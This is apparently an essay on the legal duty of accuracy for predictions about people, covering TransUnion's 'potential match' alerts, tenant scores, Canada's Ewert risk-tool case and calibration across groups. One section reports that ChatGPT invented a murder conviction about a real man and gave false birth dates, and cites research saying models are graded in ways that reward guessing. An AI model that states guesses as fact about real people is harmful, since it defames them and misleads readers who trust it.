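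O'Connell gave 5% as the rate that Accuity's software would have produced if TransUnion had used it without modifications, so it isn't clear that the rate ever fell from 5% to 0.5%. An internal email shows that the rate was already 0.4% to 0.6% in the three weeks before TransUnion removed the synonyms, so removing them can't explain a tenfold fall.

For a statistician, the false-positive rate is the share of people *not* on the list who trigger an alert. Very few people are on the list, so this is almost the same as the hit rate, and the court's term is defensible. But a car dealer who hears "a false-positive rate of 0.5%" could easily think that 99.5% of alerts are right. That figure would be a share of the people with alerts, and TransUnion had no data on how many of them were on the list. O'Connell agreed at trial that nothing showed that any alert the company had ever sold concerned a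 person on the list.

Some invented figures show how far apart the two readings are. Suppose a credit bureau checks a million names, ten of which belong to people who really are on the list, and suppose that the software catches all ten. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it also flags about 5,000 of the other 999,990. The share of alerts that are right is

$$\frac{10}{10 + 0.005 \times 999{,}990} \approx \frac{10}{5{,}010} \approx 0.2\%$$

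or about one in 500.

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10 | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 1 in 2 |

Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold made each alert ten times as likely to be correct, but an alert was still almost certainly wrong. This is because only one name in 100,000 belongs to a listed person, so false alerts on even a small percentage of the other names far outnumber the correct ones.

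Comparing dates of birth would have helped. O'Connell estimated that about 80% of the entries on the list included one. In 2011, TransUnion's analysts found that requiring full names to match and birth years to be within ten years would cut false positives to zero, a finding the plaintiffs' lawyer emphasized at trial. But the analysts had counted an alert as false if the birth dates were more than ten years apart, so the zero is weaker evidence than it seems. O'Connell said TransUnion didn't use the rule because dates appeared on the list in 10 to 15 formats, which it could not process automatically before 2013.

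### Was "potential match" true?

"Potential match" was literally true of all 8,185 people, because each had a name like one on the list and nobody had ruled out that they were the person listed. But under the rule that a true statement can be inaccurate if it is materially misleading, the label's accuracy also depends on what a reader would conclude from it.

When O'Connell was asked at his deposition whether TransUnion's clients expected that a possible match had "some reasonable basis" and might be true, he answered, "Generally, yes." Such a client would be surprised to learn that the odds were hundreds to one against the match being true. Readers can also interpret words such as "potential" very differently. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that his analysts had signed a report describing a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia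 as a "serious possibility". When he asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

There is a fair argument in defence of TransUnion's alerts. A screening tool is meant to tell a lender whom to look at more closely, and checking 500 people to find one is worthwhile if dealing with that one is a crime. TransUnion told the Treasury that some clients' auditors wanted more alerts. Its contracts forbade lenders to turn anyone down because of an alert alone, and it printed the listed person's details so that lenders could compare them with the applicant's. Little League was not misled by its name-only search because it knew that it had to check any match. A bank that had a compliance department and received the new wording was in much the same position.

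The alert appeared on a credit report, where everything else is supposed to be about the applicant, and O'Connell admitted that matching by name alone would be inappropriate for any other credit data. The argument for sending an alert applies only when the bureau can't easily rule the person out, so it doesn't justify flagging a man born in 1976 as possibly the same person as one born in 1951.

Neither appeal in *Ramirez* settled whether "potential match" is inaccurate. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict mainly because TransUnion had kept matching by name alone after the *Cortez* court told it to compare birth dates. When TransUnion pointed out that Ramirez's alert said "match" while others said "potential match", the judges answered only that the difference did not make him unfit to represent the class.

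The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) came closer. TransUnion argued that its alerts were at most misleading and not literally false, so they had not harmed anyone in the way that defamation does. The majority replied that the harm of being labelled a "potential terrorist" is close enough to that of being labelled a "terrorist". But the Court was deciding only who had suffered an injury that allowed them to sue in federal court, and it assumed that TransUnion had broken the Act. The 1,853 people whose reports had gone to lenders could sue over the accuracy of the alerts. The other 6,332 could not, because no lender had seen their alerts.

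A suit filed by the same law firm in August 2020 alleged that TransUnion was still using only first and last names and still calling the results "potential" matches, according to the National Law Review. However, O'Connell had testified in 2017 that the company eventually found a way to use birth dates.

The cases show a weakness in the British regulator's position that an organisation can satisfy the accuracy principle by recording a guess as a guess. The label "potential match" does that, but it doesn't indicate how likely the guess is to be right, which a lender needs to know to decide what to do.

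### What a score can leave out

A probability is more useful than the word "potential" because it includes the odds. If Ana's report reads "50% likely to default within a year", the landlord knows he is reading a guess and, provided that about half of the people given this prediction do default, roughly how much to rely on it.

Now suppose the company reports Ana as "high risk" instead. Her risk is two and a half times the average, so the label is true. But the landlord may take it to mean that she will probably not pay, whereas half the people in her group do. Whether this matters depends on how much risk he accepts. A landlord who refuses anybody above 25% would refuse Ana either way. One with insurance against unpaid rent might accept anyone up to 60%, so he would accept Ana if told her risk was 50% but might refuse her if told only that it was high.

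The label is harder on some other applicants than on Ana. Suppose the company calls everyone at 25% or above "high risk". The label then covers 500 of its 1,000 applicants, and 175 of those 500 (35%) default. A man in the 25% group gets the same label as Ana. A landlord whose limit is 40% would accept the man if he saw the number, but the label doesn't distinguish the man from Ana, so the landlord may refuse both. The man has a better claim than Ana that "high risk" misled the landlord, much as the Code 4 misled shops about tenants who had only quarrelled with their landlords.

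Even a percentage can omit information that changes its meaning, most importantly which event it predicts. "Default" might mean owing three months' rent or paying a week late once. If half of the people with Ana's score pay late once and only one in ten ends up owing months of rent, a landlord who thinks she has a 50% chance of owing months of rent will refuse her on a false belief. The company knows which event it counted, so it could easily state it.

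The period matters nearly as much. A 50% chance of default within five years, with the same risk each year, is a chance of about 13% within one year:

$$1 - (1 - 0.5)^{1/5} \approx 0.13$$

A landlord who offers a one-year lease and accepts a risk of up to 25% should refuse Ana if the 50% prediction covers one year and accept her if it covers five. Leaving out the period is therefore materially misleading whenever readers would assume a shorter period.

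Omitting the margin of error usually matters less. A landlord who has to decide today and has no other information should act on the best estimate, which for Ana is 50%. That holds even if the company used data on only a few people, so that chance could have moved the estimate a long way. The margin matters if he could ask for more information, such as a reference from her last landlord, because a wide margin is a good reason to ask.

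Two other omissions are harder to judge in advance. One is leaving out which population the company tested its model on. A landlord will probably assume that it included people like Ana. If it did not, the landlord is wrong, but nobody knows whether the truth would have helped or hurt her until somebody tests the model on such people. The omission is clearly misleading if the company has found that the scores run too high for them and still prints the same 50%.

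The other is missing data. When a field is empty, a model has to handle it somehow, such as by filling in an average value, and the resulting score looks just like one based on a full history. If Ana's file contains one eviction suit and no payment records, because her previous landlords never reported any, a reader will think that the company weighed her record and found it poor, when it had hardly any record to weigh. The omission would change a decision if ordinary payment records would move her from 50% to below the landlord's limit. The company can estimate how often that happens by recalculating the scores of applicants with full files after removing their payment records.

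An agency can't print every caveat, and a page of them would hide the ones that matter. Every report should include the predicted event and the period, because they take only a few words and can reverse a decision. A warning about the population or missing data is needed only when the agency knows, or could easily find out, that the problem affects that person's score.

### A credit score for the wrong scale

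A number can also mislead readers who think it is on a different scale. Gary Sgouros, the plaintiff in *Sgouros v. TransUnion Corp* (N.D. Ill. 2023), bought a package from TransUnion's website in June 2013 that included a credit score. He alleged that a car dealer's lender had a score for him that was more than 100 points lower, and refused him the loan he wanted because of it. TransUnion had sold him a VantageScore 1.0, but most lenders used FICO scores.

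VantageScore 1.0 ran from 501 to 990, and FICO's general score runs from 300 to 850. A buyer who sees a score of 700 and has FICO's scale in mind will think he is well above the middle, but 700 was below the middle of VantageScore's scale. Sgouros argued that the same number stood for entirely different probabilities of default on the two scales. His VantageScore could have misled him in this way even if it was the correct output of a model that ranked people well.

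He sued under a neighbouring section of the Act rather than under the accuracy duty. That section applies when an agency gives a consumer a credit score. The score must either come from a model that the agency distributes widely for home loans, or help the consumer understand how scoring models assess his credit behaviour and predict his future behaviour. Both sides agreed that VantageScore 1.0 failed the first option, so the dispute was about the second.

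Nine years after Sgouros filed the suit, the judge refused to let him represent other buyers. She reasoned that a score can teach people something about their credit even if lenders don't use it, and that whether it did would vary from buyer to buyer. Sgouros was also a weak plaintiff. He testified that he had known since September 2012 that the score was not a FICO score and was "useless", that he bought it after he got the car loan, and that he never read the explanations that came with it.

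The judge did not decide whether the score misled anybody. He is right that a score need not resemble FICO's to be useful, but a buyer who reads a bare 700 on the wrong scale learns little about his standing with lenders. The explanations might have prevented this for buyers who read them. It would be better to print, next to the number, how many people in a hundred with that score fail to repay, since that figure would mean the same thing on any scale. Separately, in January 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered TransUnion and Equifax to pay more than $23 million between them, partly for implying in their advertising that the scores they sold to consumers were the ones lenders typically used.

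### Invented facts about real people

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. When somebody asks a chatbot about a person its training data barely mention, the answer may be a guess stated as fact, without a word like "potential" or a percentage to show that it is uncertain.

Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues asked a leading model three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that developers encourage such guessing by grading models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so a model always does better by guessing.

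The Vienna-based privacy group noyb brought such a case to the Austrian data protection authority in April 2024. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying it could block certain answers only by blocking everything about the person. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart, which supervises OpenAI's European business. The Irish regulator received it in September 2024 and was still handling it in March 2025.

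That month noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, about a much more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had started searching the web for such questions and no longer repeated the story. Noyb objected that OpenAI had not shown that the model itself no longer contained the false information.

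The sentence about Holmen is a claim that he was convicted, which anyone can check against court records. Readers wouldn't take it as an estimate, and the process that generated it doesn't change its meaning. So a company could not convincingly defend such output as a mere prediction of words under the German argument that opinions can't be inaccurate.

Regulators have also mostly focused on the output. Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped ChatGPT in the country in March 2023, citing, among other reasons, that its answers about people did not always match reality. One of its conditions for letting the service return was that people could have false data about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased. The Hamburg authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model does not itself store personal data, but that people's rights still apply to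 a chatbot's output about them. If that is right, Holmen could demand that ChatGPT stop producing the story, but not that OpenAI rebuild the model.

The British ICO said in a 2024 consultation on generative AI that how accurate a model must be depends on its purpose. In its view, a model that helps game designers invent plots need not be accurate, but one that summarises customers' complaints must be. This test is hard to apply to a general chatbot, because people use it for both kinds of task. But a user who asks who a named person is wants facts, and the company that runs the chatbot knows that people ask such questions.

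### Does a disclaimer cure it?

OpenAI warns users under the chat window that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. The argument for relying on this warning is the one TransUnion made for "potential match", that a statement misleads nobody if the reader has been told it may be wrong.

An American court accepted a version of this in May 2025. ChatGPT had given a journalist, Frederick Riehl, a false summary of a real lawsuit. According to the summary, the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could get things wrong, and a message that it could not open the document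 he linked to. He also had the real complaint, and worked out within about an hour and a half that the story was false. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on readers who have nothing to compare the answer with, such as an employer who types in an applicant's name.

European authorities have been less receptive. A taskforce of data protection authorities reported in May 2024 that users are likely to take ChatGPT's statements about people as accurate, whether or not they are. It thought warnings help a company be transparent but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim that the campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money. The order was an interim one under the law on damaging statements, and it concerned an association, not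 a person, but the court treated Grok's claim as a statement for which xAI was responsible.

The taskforce has the stronger argument. A notice that applies equally to every answer doesn't help the reader tell the invented ones from the rest. Suppose that 95 of a chatbot's 100 statements about people are true. A reader who remembers the notice should believe each of them with 95% confidence, including the one about the murdered children. Nearly all of TransUnion's alerts were wrong, so lenders who checked a few would soon have found out, whereas users of a chatbot that is usually right learn to stop checking.

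A specific warning, such as "I found no reliable source for this person's date of birth", can do better because it identifies the doubtful statement. A link to a page that the reader can open does the same. Either is closer to the landlord's "50% within a year" than to "potential match".

A general notice also doesn't affect a person's right under the GDPR to have inaccurate statements about them corrected, which applies however careful the company was. The notice might reduce the damages OpenAI owes for the first wrong birthday, since the company could not have known. But once the person has sent in the right date, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not justify continuing to give the wrong one.

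## Accuracy for a group: the Ewert case

A landlord who reads Ana's 50% will probably assume that the company tested its model on people like her. The leading case about failing to run such a test concerns Canada's federal prisons.

Jeffrey Ewert is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He identifies as Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. In April 2000 he complained to the Correctional Service of Canada (CSC), which runs the federal prisons, about the tests it used to judge how dangerous he was. Psychologists had developed the tests mostly on non-Indigenous people, and he argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled partly for him.

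Ewert won under section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act, which requires the Correctional Service of Canada (CSC) to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible".

### Five tools

Justice Phelan described the tools in the Federal Court's 2015 trial judgment, *Ewert v. Canada*. The Hare Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R) scores a person on 20 traits and behaviours. Its designer meant it to detect psychopathy, but psychologists also use it to predict reoffending. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide estimate the probability that someone will commit a new violent or sexual offence within a set period in the community, and both give the PCL-R score more weight than any other factor. The Static-99 uses facts that don't change to estimate the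 risk of sexual and violent reoffending among men convicted of a sexual offence. The Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender rates the risk of sexual reoffending and how much treatment has changed it.

The PCL-R did Ewert the most harm. Its Factor 1 covers personality traits, such as glibness and superficial charm, and Factor 2 covers past behaviour, such as juvenile delinquency. Psychologists put him at the 100th percentile on Factor 1 in 1995 and the 98th in 1999. On Factor 2 he was at the 51st and then the 61st, about average for a prisoner. Averaging the two factors put him above the cut-off for psychopathy.

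The scores contributed to Ewert's security ratings and to at least three refusals of escorted trips outside prison. When another patient in a treatment programme falsely accused him of inappropriate behaviour, staff disbelieved Ewert because of his PCL-R score. Phelan doubted much of what Ewert said and thought his own behaviour had sometimes counted against him, but accepted that the scores had also counted against him.

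### What the experts knew

According to Public Safety Canada's *What We Know and Don’t Know About Risk Assessment with Offenders*, every risk assessment tool relies on the assumption that the person assessed does not differ, in ways that matter to risk, from the people in the research behind it. A tool is valid for a person's group when there is evidence that it predicts as well as claimed for that group.

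Stephen Hart, the psychologist who testified for Ewert, thought it more likely than not that the tools worked differently for Indigenous people. He couldn't say whether the bias was small enough to tolerate or profound. Researchers could find out by comparing Indigenous and non-Indigenous people to see whether the test items cluster in the same way, whether each item measures the same thing, and whether equal scores go with equal rates of reoffending. Nobody had completed such studies for these tools.

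Marnie Rice, the government's expert, saw no cultural bias. She had not disclosed in her report that she helped write the manuals for two of the tools, and Phelan gave her evidence little weight. She relied on a 2013 study in which the PCL-R did predict reoffending among Indigenous prisoners. But the predictive power came mainly from Factor 2, and Factor 1 had none. Factor 1 was what made Ewert look like a psychopath. (The study was small, so it is weak evidence both for the tool and against it.)

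CSC had reason to worry about its tools before the trial. It had already stopped using another tool on Indigenous prisoners over concerns about cultural bias. In 2003 it told Ewert that it was reviewing its tools, but no evidence emerged that it finished the review. In *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*, Matychuk quotes an internal CSC email whose writer expected Ewert to win, adding "And rightly so!", and believed that such tools artificially inflated the ratings of Indigenous prisoners.

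### The majority's two steps

Phelan found that CSC had broken section 24(1). The Federal Court of Appeal reversed his decision in 2016 because Ewert had not proved that the tools gave false results. The Supreme Court restored the finding by seven votes to two.

The Court first had to decide whether a test result is "information". The government argued that CSC only had to gather and record information properly. Justice Wagner, for the majority, replied that a high risk of violent reoffending is information about an offender in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the section covers "any information". Parliament could have written "accurately recorded" if it had meant only that.

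The government also argued, much as some German lawyers do, that a score cannot be accurate or inaccurate and can only predict well or badly. Wagner answered that the duty could then mean relying on scores that predict strongly rather than poorly. He added that a result is accurate if it corresponds to the person's risk of reoffending. His first answer is close to discrimination in the statistical sense and his second to calibration, but the judgment doesn't separate them.

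The second question was whether CSC had taken all reasonable steps to make sure the tools were accurate. Because the duty was to take those steps, Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were wrong. In practice he had to show some reason for doubt, and he did. CSC had known of the concern since 2000 but had done no research on these tools, although such research was feasible and other countries had done some. Wagner also relied on section 4(g) of the Act, under which prison practices must respect cultural differences and respond to the special needs of women, Indigenous people and others. He noted that a tool that fails for a group might also underestimate its members' risk, which would endanger the public.

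### The dissent

Justice Rowe, joined by Justice Côté, thought section 24(1) covered only facts such as a prisoner's age, criminal record and conduct in prison. On this reading, CSC would have to correct Ewert's file if he scored at the 98th percentile and the file said 89th. If Ewert thought the test itself was bad, he should ask a court to review the decisions that CSC based on it. Rowe argued that "information" plainly means facts of this kind in the next subsection, which lets prisoners request corrections to it, and that a word should not change its meaning between neighbouring subsections. Wagner answered that the next subsection has its own express limits and section 24(1) does not.

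Rowe also asked how valid a test must be to count as "accurate". He thought that a thermometer is either accurate or not, whereas the validity of a psychological test is a matter of degree. The majority set no threshold and didn't need one, because a court can find that doing nothing is unreasonable without deciding how valid a test must be. The threshold becomes important once someone has done the research and found the test only moderately valid.

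### Why the Charter claims failed

All nine judges rejected Ewert's additional constitutional claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Under section 7, which protects liberty and security of the person, he had to show that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection with predicting reoffending. Hart's evidence could not show that, since he allowed that the bias might be small. Under section 15, which guarantees equality, Ewert needed evidence that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk, but the trial had established only that they might be less accurate for them.

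Because the research had not been done, Ewert won his statutory claim but lost his constitutional ones. Cunliffe (2020) argues in *Charter Rights, State Expertise* that the Supreme Court puts a heavy burden of evidence on people who challenge the state's specialist knowledge, and has largely failed to consider how this affects the practical value of their rights. Her criticism is persuasive here because CSC held the prisoners' records and scores, so its failure to study them protected it from the more serious finding of a constitutional breach.

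### What the Court ordered

The Court declared that CSC had breached section 24(1). It did not ban the tools, cancel any decision about Ewert or restore Phelan's temporary order barring CSC from using their results on him. To keep using the tools, CSC had to research whether they work differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the findings, it might have to change how it used them or stop using them on those prisoners.

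### What has happened since

A government department did some of the research. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* summarises a 2019 study of 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white men with convictions for sexual crimes, all of whom the authorities had already classed as high in risk or need. The researchers tested Static-99R, a revision of one of Ewert's five tools, and a related tool, Static-2002R. These are the AUCs for sexual reoffending over ten years:

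| Tool | Indigenous men | White men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static-99R | 0.66 (375 men) | 0.72 (848 men) |
| Static-2002R | 0.61 (101 men) | 0.72 (416 men) |

Static-99R's predicted rates matched the Indigenous men's actual rates well, while Static-2002R's were too high. The researchers concluded that the evidence justified using Static-99R on Indigenous men, but not Static-2002R.

The AUCs alone don't justify treating the tools so differently. If a fifth of the 101 men reoffended, chance could easily shift the AUC of 0.61 by 0.07 in either direction. The calibration results are a better reason, though they come from the same small sample, and the department says its conclusion on Static-2002R could change. Static-99R was also worse at ranking Indigenous men by risk than at ranking white men. Rowe's question about how good is good enough applies to the AUC of 0.66.

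The study did not cover the PCL-R or the other three tools. Indigenous Watchdog reproduces a 2019–20 recommendation that CSC publicly explain how it would respond to the ruling and hire outside experts to test every tool it used on Indigenous offenders. That suggests CSC had done neither a year after it lost the case. The Government of British Columbia tested its corrections tool separately for Indigenous clients and reported that the tool predicted reoffending well for them.

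A newer case concerns the Custody Rating Scale, which CSC has used since 1991 to help set prisoners' security levels. Two Indigenous women sought to bring a class action, alleging that the scale rates Indigenous women as more dangerous than they are. In *Kahnapace v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2023), the Federal Court refused to let the case proceed as a class action and did not decide whether the scale predicts properly for Indigenous women. In March 2025, the Federal Court of Appeal in *Michel v. Canada (Attorney General)* gave one of the women one chance to rewrite her claim and apply again. Nobody disputed that Indigenous women as a group receive higher security ratings than other women, but the experts disagreed about whether those ratings are too high for the women's actual risk. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Aileen Michel v. AGC*, the appeal court accepted that discrimination in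 the aggregate could support a Charter claim even if the scale had not overrated the woman who sued. The courts appear not to have ruled on a new application since.

Parliament also changed the Act in June 2019. When CSC makes a decision about an Indigenous offender, it must now consider the history and systemic factors affecting Indigenous peoples, but when assessing risk it may count them only if they could lower the risk. This rule serves fairness more than accuracy, since an accurate forecast would count a factor whether it raised or lowered the risk. Hill and Wolfe (2020), in *Ewert v. Canada*, give the reason for such a rule when they object that the tools rely on fixed facts such as schooling, work history and criminal record, which for Indigenous people partly reflect the effects of colonialism. That objection could apply even to a tool that predicted well from those facts.

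### Right for the whole, wrong for both parts

Ewert, in *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*, a chapter he later wrote about the case, names "the Fallacy of Division" in his subtitle. This is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole is true of each part. In statistics, the safeguard against it is calibration within groups. A model has this property if, in each group $g$, the people to whom it gives a probability $v$ have the event at that rate:

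$$P(y = 1 \mid p = v,\ \text{group} = g) = v$$

Model B, the tenant model behind Ana's score, gives 300 applicants a 25% chance of default, and 75 of them do default. Now suppose that 100 of the 300 have short credit histories:

| Applicants given 25% | Number | Defaulted | Default rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short credit history | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 200 | 65 | 32.5% |
| All | 300 | 75 | 25% |

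The 25% figure is accurate for the 300 people as a group, but it overstates the risk of those with short histories by 15 percentage points and understates everyone else's by 7.5.

This costs the landlord money too. At the same costs as before (3 for a default, 1 for a good tenant turned away), he loses 225 whether he accepts all 300 or refuses them all. If he knew about the split, he would accept the 100 and refuse the 200, and lose 30 + 135 = 165. Yet an overall test would hardly show the problem, because predicting 10% and 32.5% for the two groups improves model B's Brier score only from 0.130 to 0.127.

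### Many groups at once

The same applicants also differ in age, sex, neighbourhood and other traits, and a model that is calibrated for groups defined by one trait may not be calibrated for groups defined by another. Multicalibration requires a model to be at least approximately calibrated within every group on a long list, including groups that overlap.

One can get there by repairing an existing model. The company looks for a group and a score at which the prediction and the default rate differ, moves those people's predictions by the size of the gap, and looks again. If the group is a share $w$ of all applicants and the gap is $d$, the repair lowers the Brier score by

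$$w \times d^2$$

Moving the applicants with short histories from 25% to 10%, for example, lowers the Brier score by 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.00225. If the company repairs only gaps of at least 10 points that affect at least 5% of applicants, each repair lowers the score by at least 0.0005. The score can't fall below zero, so model B, which starts at 0.13, needs at most 260 repairs. On the data used for the repairs, making the model accurate for more groups also improves its overall score.

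It is difficult to find enough data. Measuring a default rate of about 25% to within five percentage points takes roughly 290 people. Checking ten yes-or-no traits one at a time across model B's three scores takes about 1,700 applicants if they are evenly spread, because the same people can be used to check every trait. Checking every combination of the ten traits means 1,024 groups at three scores each, or about 890,000 applicants. Even checking a single group takes many applicants if the group is rare. If it makes up 2% of applicants, the company needs about 43,500 applicants to have 290 of its members at each score.

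The gap for people with short histories is almost certainly real. If their true default rate were 25%, a group of 100 would have 10 or fewer defaults less than once in a thousand times. With only 20 such people, two defaults would be weak evidence of a gap.

### Equal calibration, unequal errors

Critics of risk tools often ask instead that a tool make mistakes equally often in each group. In general, no tool can do this and also be calibrated within each group if the groups' base rates differ. The base rates differed in the Public Safety Canada study, where 16.2% of the Indigenous men and 11.9% of the white men committed another sexual offence within five years.

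Suppose a tool rates every prisoner's risk of reoffending as either 10% or 50%, and is perfectly calibrated in each of two groups of 1,000. The prison puts everyone rated 50% in higher security.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 20% | 30% |
| Given 50% | 250, of whom 125 reoffend | 500, of whom 250 reoffend |
| Given 10% | 750, of whom 75 reoffend | 500, of whom 50 reoffend |
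| Non-reoffenders in higher security | 125 of 800 (16%) | 250 of 700 (36%) |
| Reoffenders the tool missed | 75 of 200 (38%) | 50 of 300 (17%) |

A 50% prediction is correct in both groups, but a man in group 2 who would never reoffend is more than twice as likely to be placed in higher security as his counterpart in group 1.

A short proof shows that this isn't a quirk of the numbers. Let $b$ be a group's base rate, $m_1$ the average probability that the tool gives to its members who reoffend, and $m_0$ the average for those who don't. If the tool is calibrated in the group, its average probability there equals the base rate:

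$$b\,m_1 + (1-b)\,m_0 = b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m_0 = \frac{b}{1-b}\,(1 - m_1)$$

If reoffenders get the same average $m_1$ in both groups, then non-reoffenders get a higher average in the group with the higher base rate. The averages for non-reoffenders are equal only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect ($m_1 = 1$).

A duty of accuracy fits calibration better than equal error rates. To equalise errors between the groups, the prison would have to report a risk it knows to be wrong for one of them, or apply different cut-offs to them. Different cut-offs may be justified, but they change the decision without changing the information behind it. Wagner's worry that tools might overestimate Indigenous prisoners' risk describes a calibration error, which CSC could correct. Correcting it would not remove the whole gap in security ratings if recorded reoffending differs between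 the groups. Recorded reoffending includes only what the authorities detect, so a tool's predictions can match the records of a heavily policed group and still overstate how often its members offend.

### Do equal scores mean the same?

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, the philosopher Lily Hu (2024) disputes the claim, made by many writers on fairness, that calibration within groups makes a score "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. She imagines a tool that gives a score of 8 to equal numbers of people from eight groups, which differ by race, age and sex. Among those with an 8, the predicted event happens to 80% of Black people, 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds and 80% of 35-year-olds, but to 92.5% of men and only 67.5% of women.

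Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her chance looks like 80% if we class her by race or age alone, 67.5% by sex alone, and 70% by all three. Calibration by race can't settle which figure to believe. If we already knew the right group for each person, we could look up that group's rate and would not need the calibration guarantee. We also can't demand calibration in every possible group, because only a perfect predictor achieves that. For any other model, we could always put the people it got wrong in a group of their own.

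The best reply gives up the claim about Emily and claims only that, if scores are calibrated by race, someone who knows just a person's score and race has no reason to read the score differently because of race. Hu considers similar group-level claims and finds that they offer little comfort to the person with the score. She's right about that, but under an accuracy duty the test is mainly needed to catch errors. If the 100 applicants with short histories default at 10%, the company's 25% estimate is wrong for an identifiable set of people, whichever other groups they belong to. Ewert made this kind of complaint, so he had to establish only that CSC had ignored a likely error, not what his own score meant.

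### Which groups, and who does the research?

Rowe asked whether CSC must now test its tools separately for Métis and other Indigenous prisoners, for people who live on and off reserves, and for men and women. He expected courts to struggle to draw such lines. Ewert's own background shows the difficulty, since he is Métis but grew up in a white suburban family. Hart testified that belonging to a culture is a matter of degree.

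The majority's reasoning partly answers the question. CSC had to investigate because there was a credible, long-standing reason to doubt the tools for Indigenous prisoners, because the research was feasible, and because the scores affected people's liberty. Section 4(g) also names some of the groups that matter. The accuracy duties in the FCRA and the GDPR don't name any groups, but the other considerations still apply. A company whose model relies on payment records has an obvious reason to doubt its predictions for tenants with few records, but not for left-handed tenants. It already holds the outcomes for tenants with few records, so it can test the model on them.

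The organisation that uses the score should normally have to test it. Phelan thought it hardly practical for one litigant to run such studies, and he rejected an attempt by CSC's former head of research to pass responsibility to the psychologists CSC hired. Matychuk observes that the appeal court's approach would have required Ewert to provide evidence that only his opponent could produce. But the organisation and the tool's designers both have an interest in the result, which is a good reason to use outside researchers.

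A single organisation may not have enough cases from a small group to check a score's accuracy for that group. The Public Safety Canada researchers pooled five samples and still had only 101 Indigenous men for one of their tests. When even pooled data include too few cases, an organisation can follow Hart's recommendation for Indigenous prisoners and treat the score as one piece of evidence within a fuller assessment of the person.

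## Accuracy for one person: the reference class problem

Suppose the company has fixed every fault Ana could find. Her file is correct and complete, half the people with her score default, and the percentages are also accurate for people with short credit histories and every other group the company can test. Ana can still ask whether the 50% is true of her.

The figure comes from 200 applicants whose payment histories and court records produced the same score. But Ana has things in common with other applicants too. Say she is a nurse, which the model ignores, and that 80 of the 1,000 applicants are nurses:

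| Applicants | Number | Defaulted | Default rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Same score as Ana | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Nurses | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Nurses with the same score as Ana | 4 | 1 | 25% |

Every row is a correct count of a set of people that includes her. Statisticians assign a probability to one person using the outcomes of a set of people, called a reference class. The reference class problem is that a person, like Hu's Emily, belongs to many reference classes with different rates, and the counts do not show which rate is hers. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whom Höltgen quotes, described this problem in 1949. Learning her outcome does not solve it, because either outcome is consistent with every rate in the table.

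### Choosing a class

Reichenbach advised using the most specific class with reliable figures. That rules out 20%, because the nurses and the people with Ana's score are both narrower classes than all applicants. It does not help with the choice between 50% and 10%, since neither of those classes contains the other. The class that combines them has only four members, and one default among four people is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 70%. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, says that most philosophers follow Reichenbach in thinking that one can draw no conclusion in such a case, but he disagrees with them.

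A statistician would usually fill the gap with an assumption. The odds of default are 1 to 4 among all applicants, 1 to 1 among people with Ana's score and 1 to 9 among nurses. If being a nurse changes the odds by the same factor whatever a person's score, the odds for a nurse with Ana's score are

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{1/4} \times \frac{1/9}{1/4} = \frac{4}{9}$$

or a probability of about 31%. A landlord whose limit is 40% would refuse Ana at 50% and accept her at 31%. But nobody counted the 31%. It depends on an assumption about nurses with bad records, and the company has only four of them to test it on.

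The figure may never settle as the company adds more facts about Ana. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, calls the value it would settle on "deep" risk and sees little evidence that such a value exists. Evidence would be hard to gather, because each added fact shrinks the set of people who match, until the class contains only Ana and its default rate is 0% or 100%.

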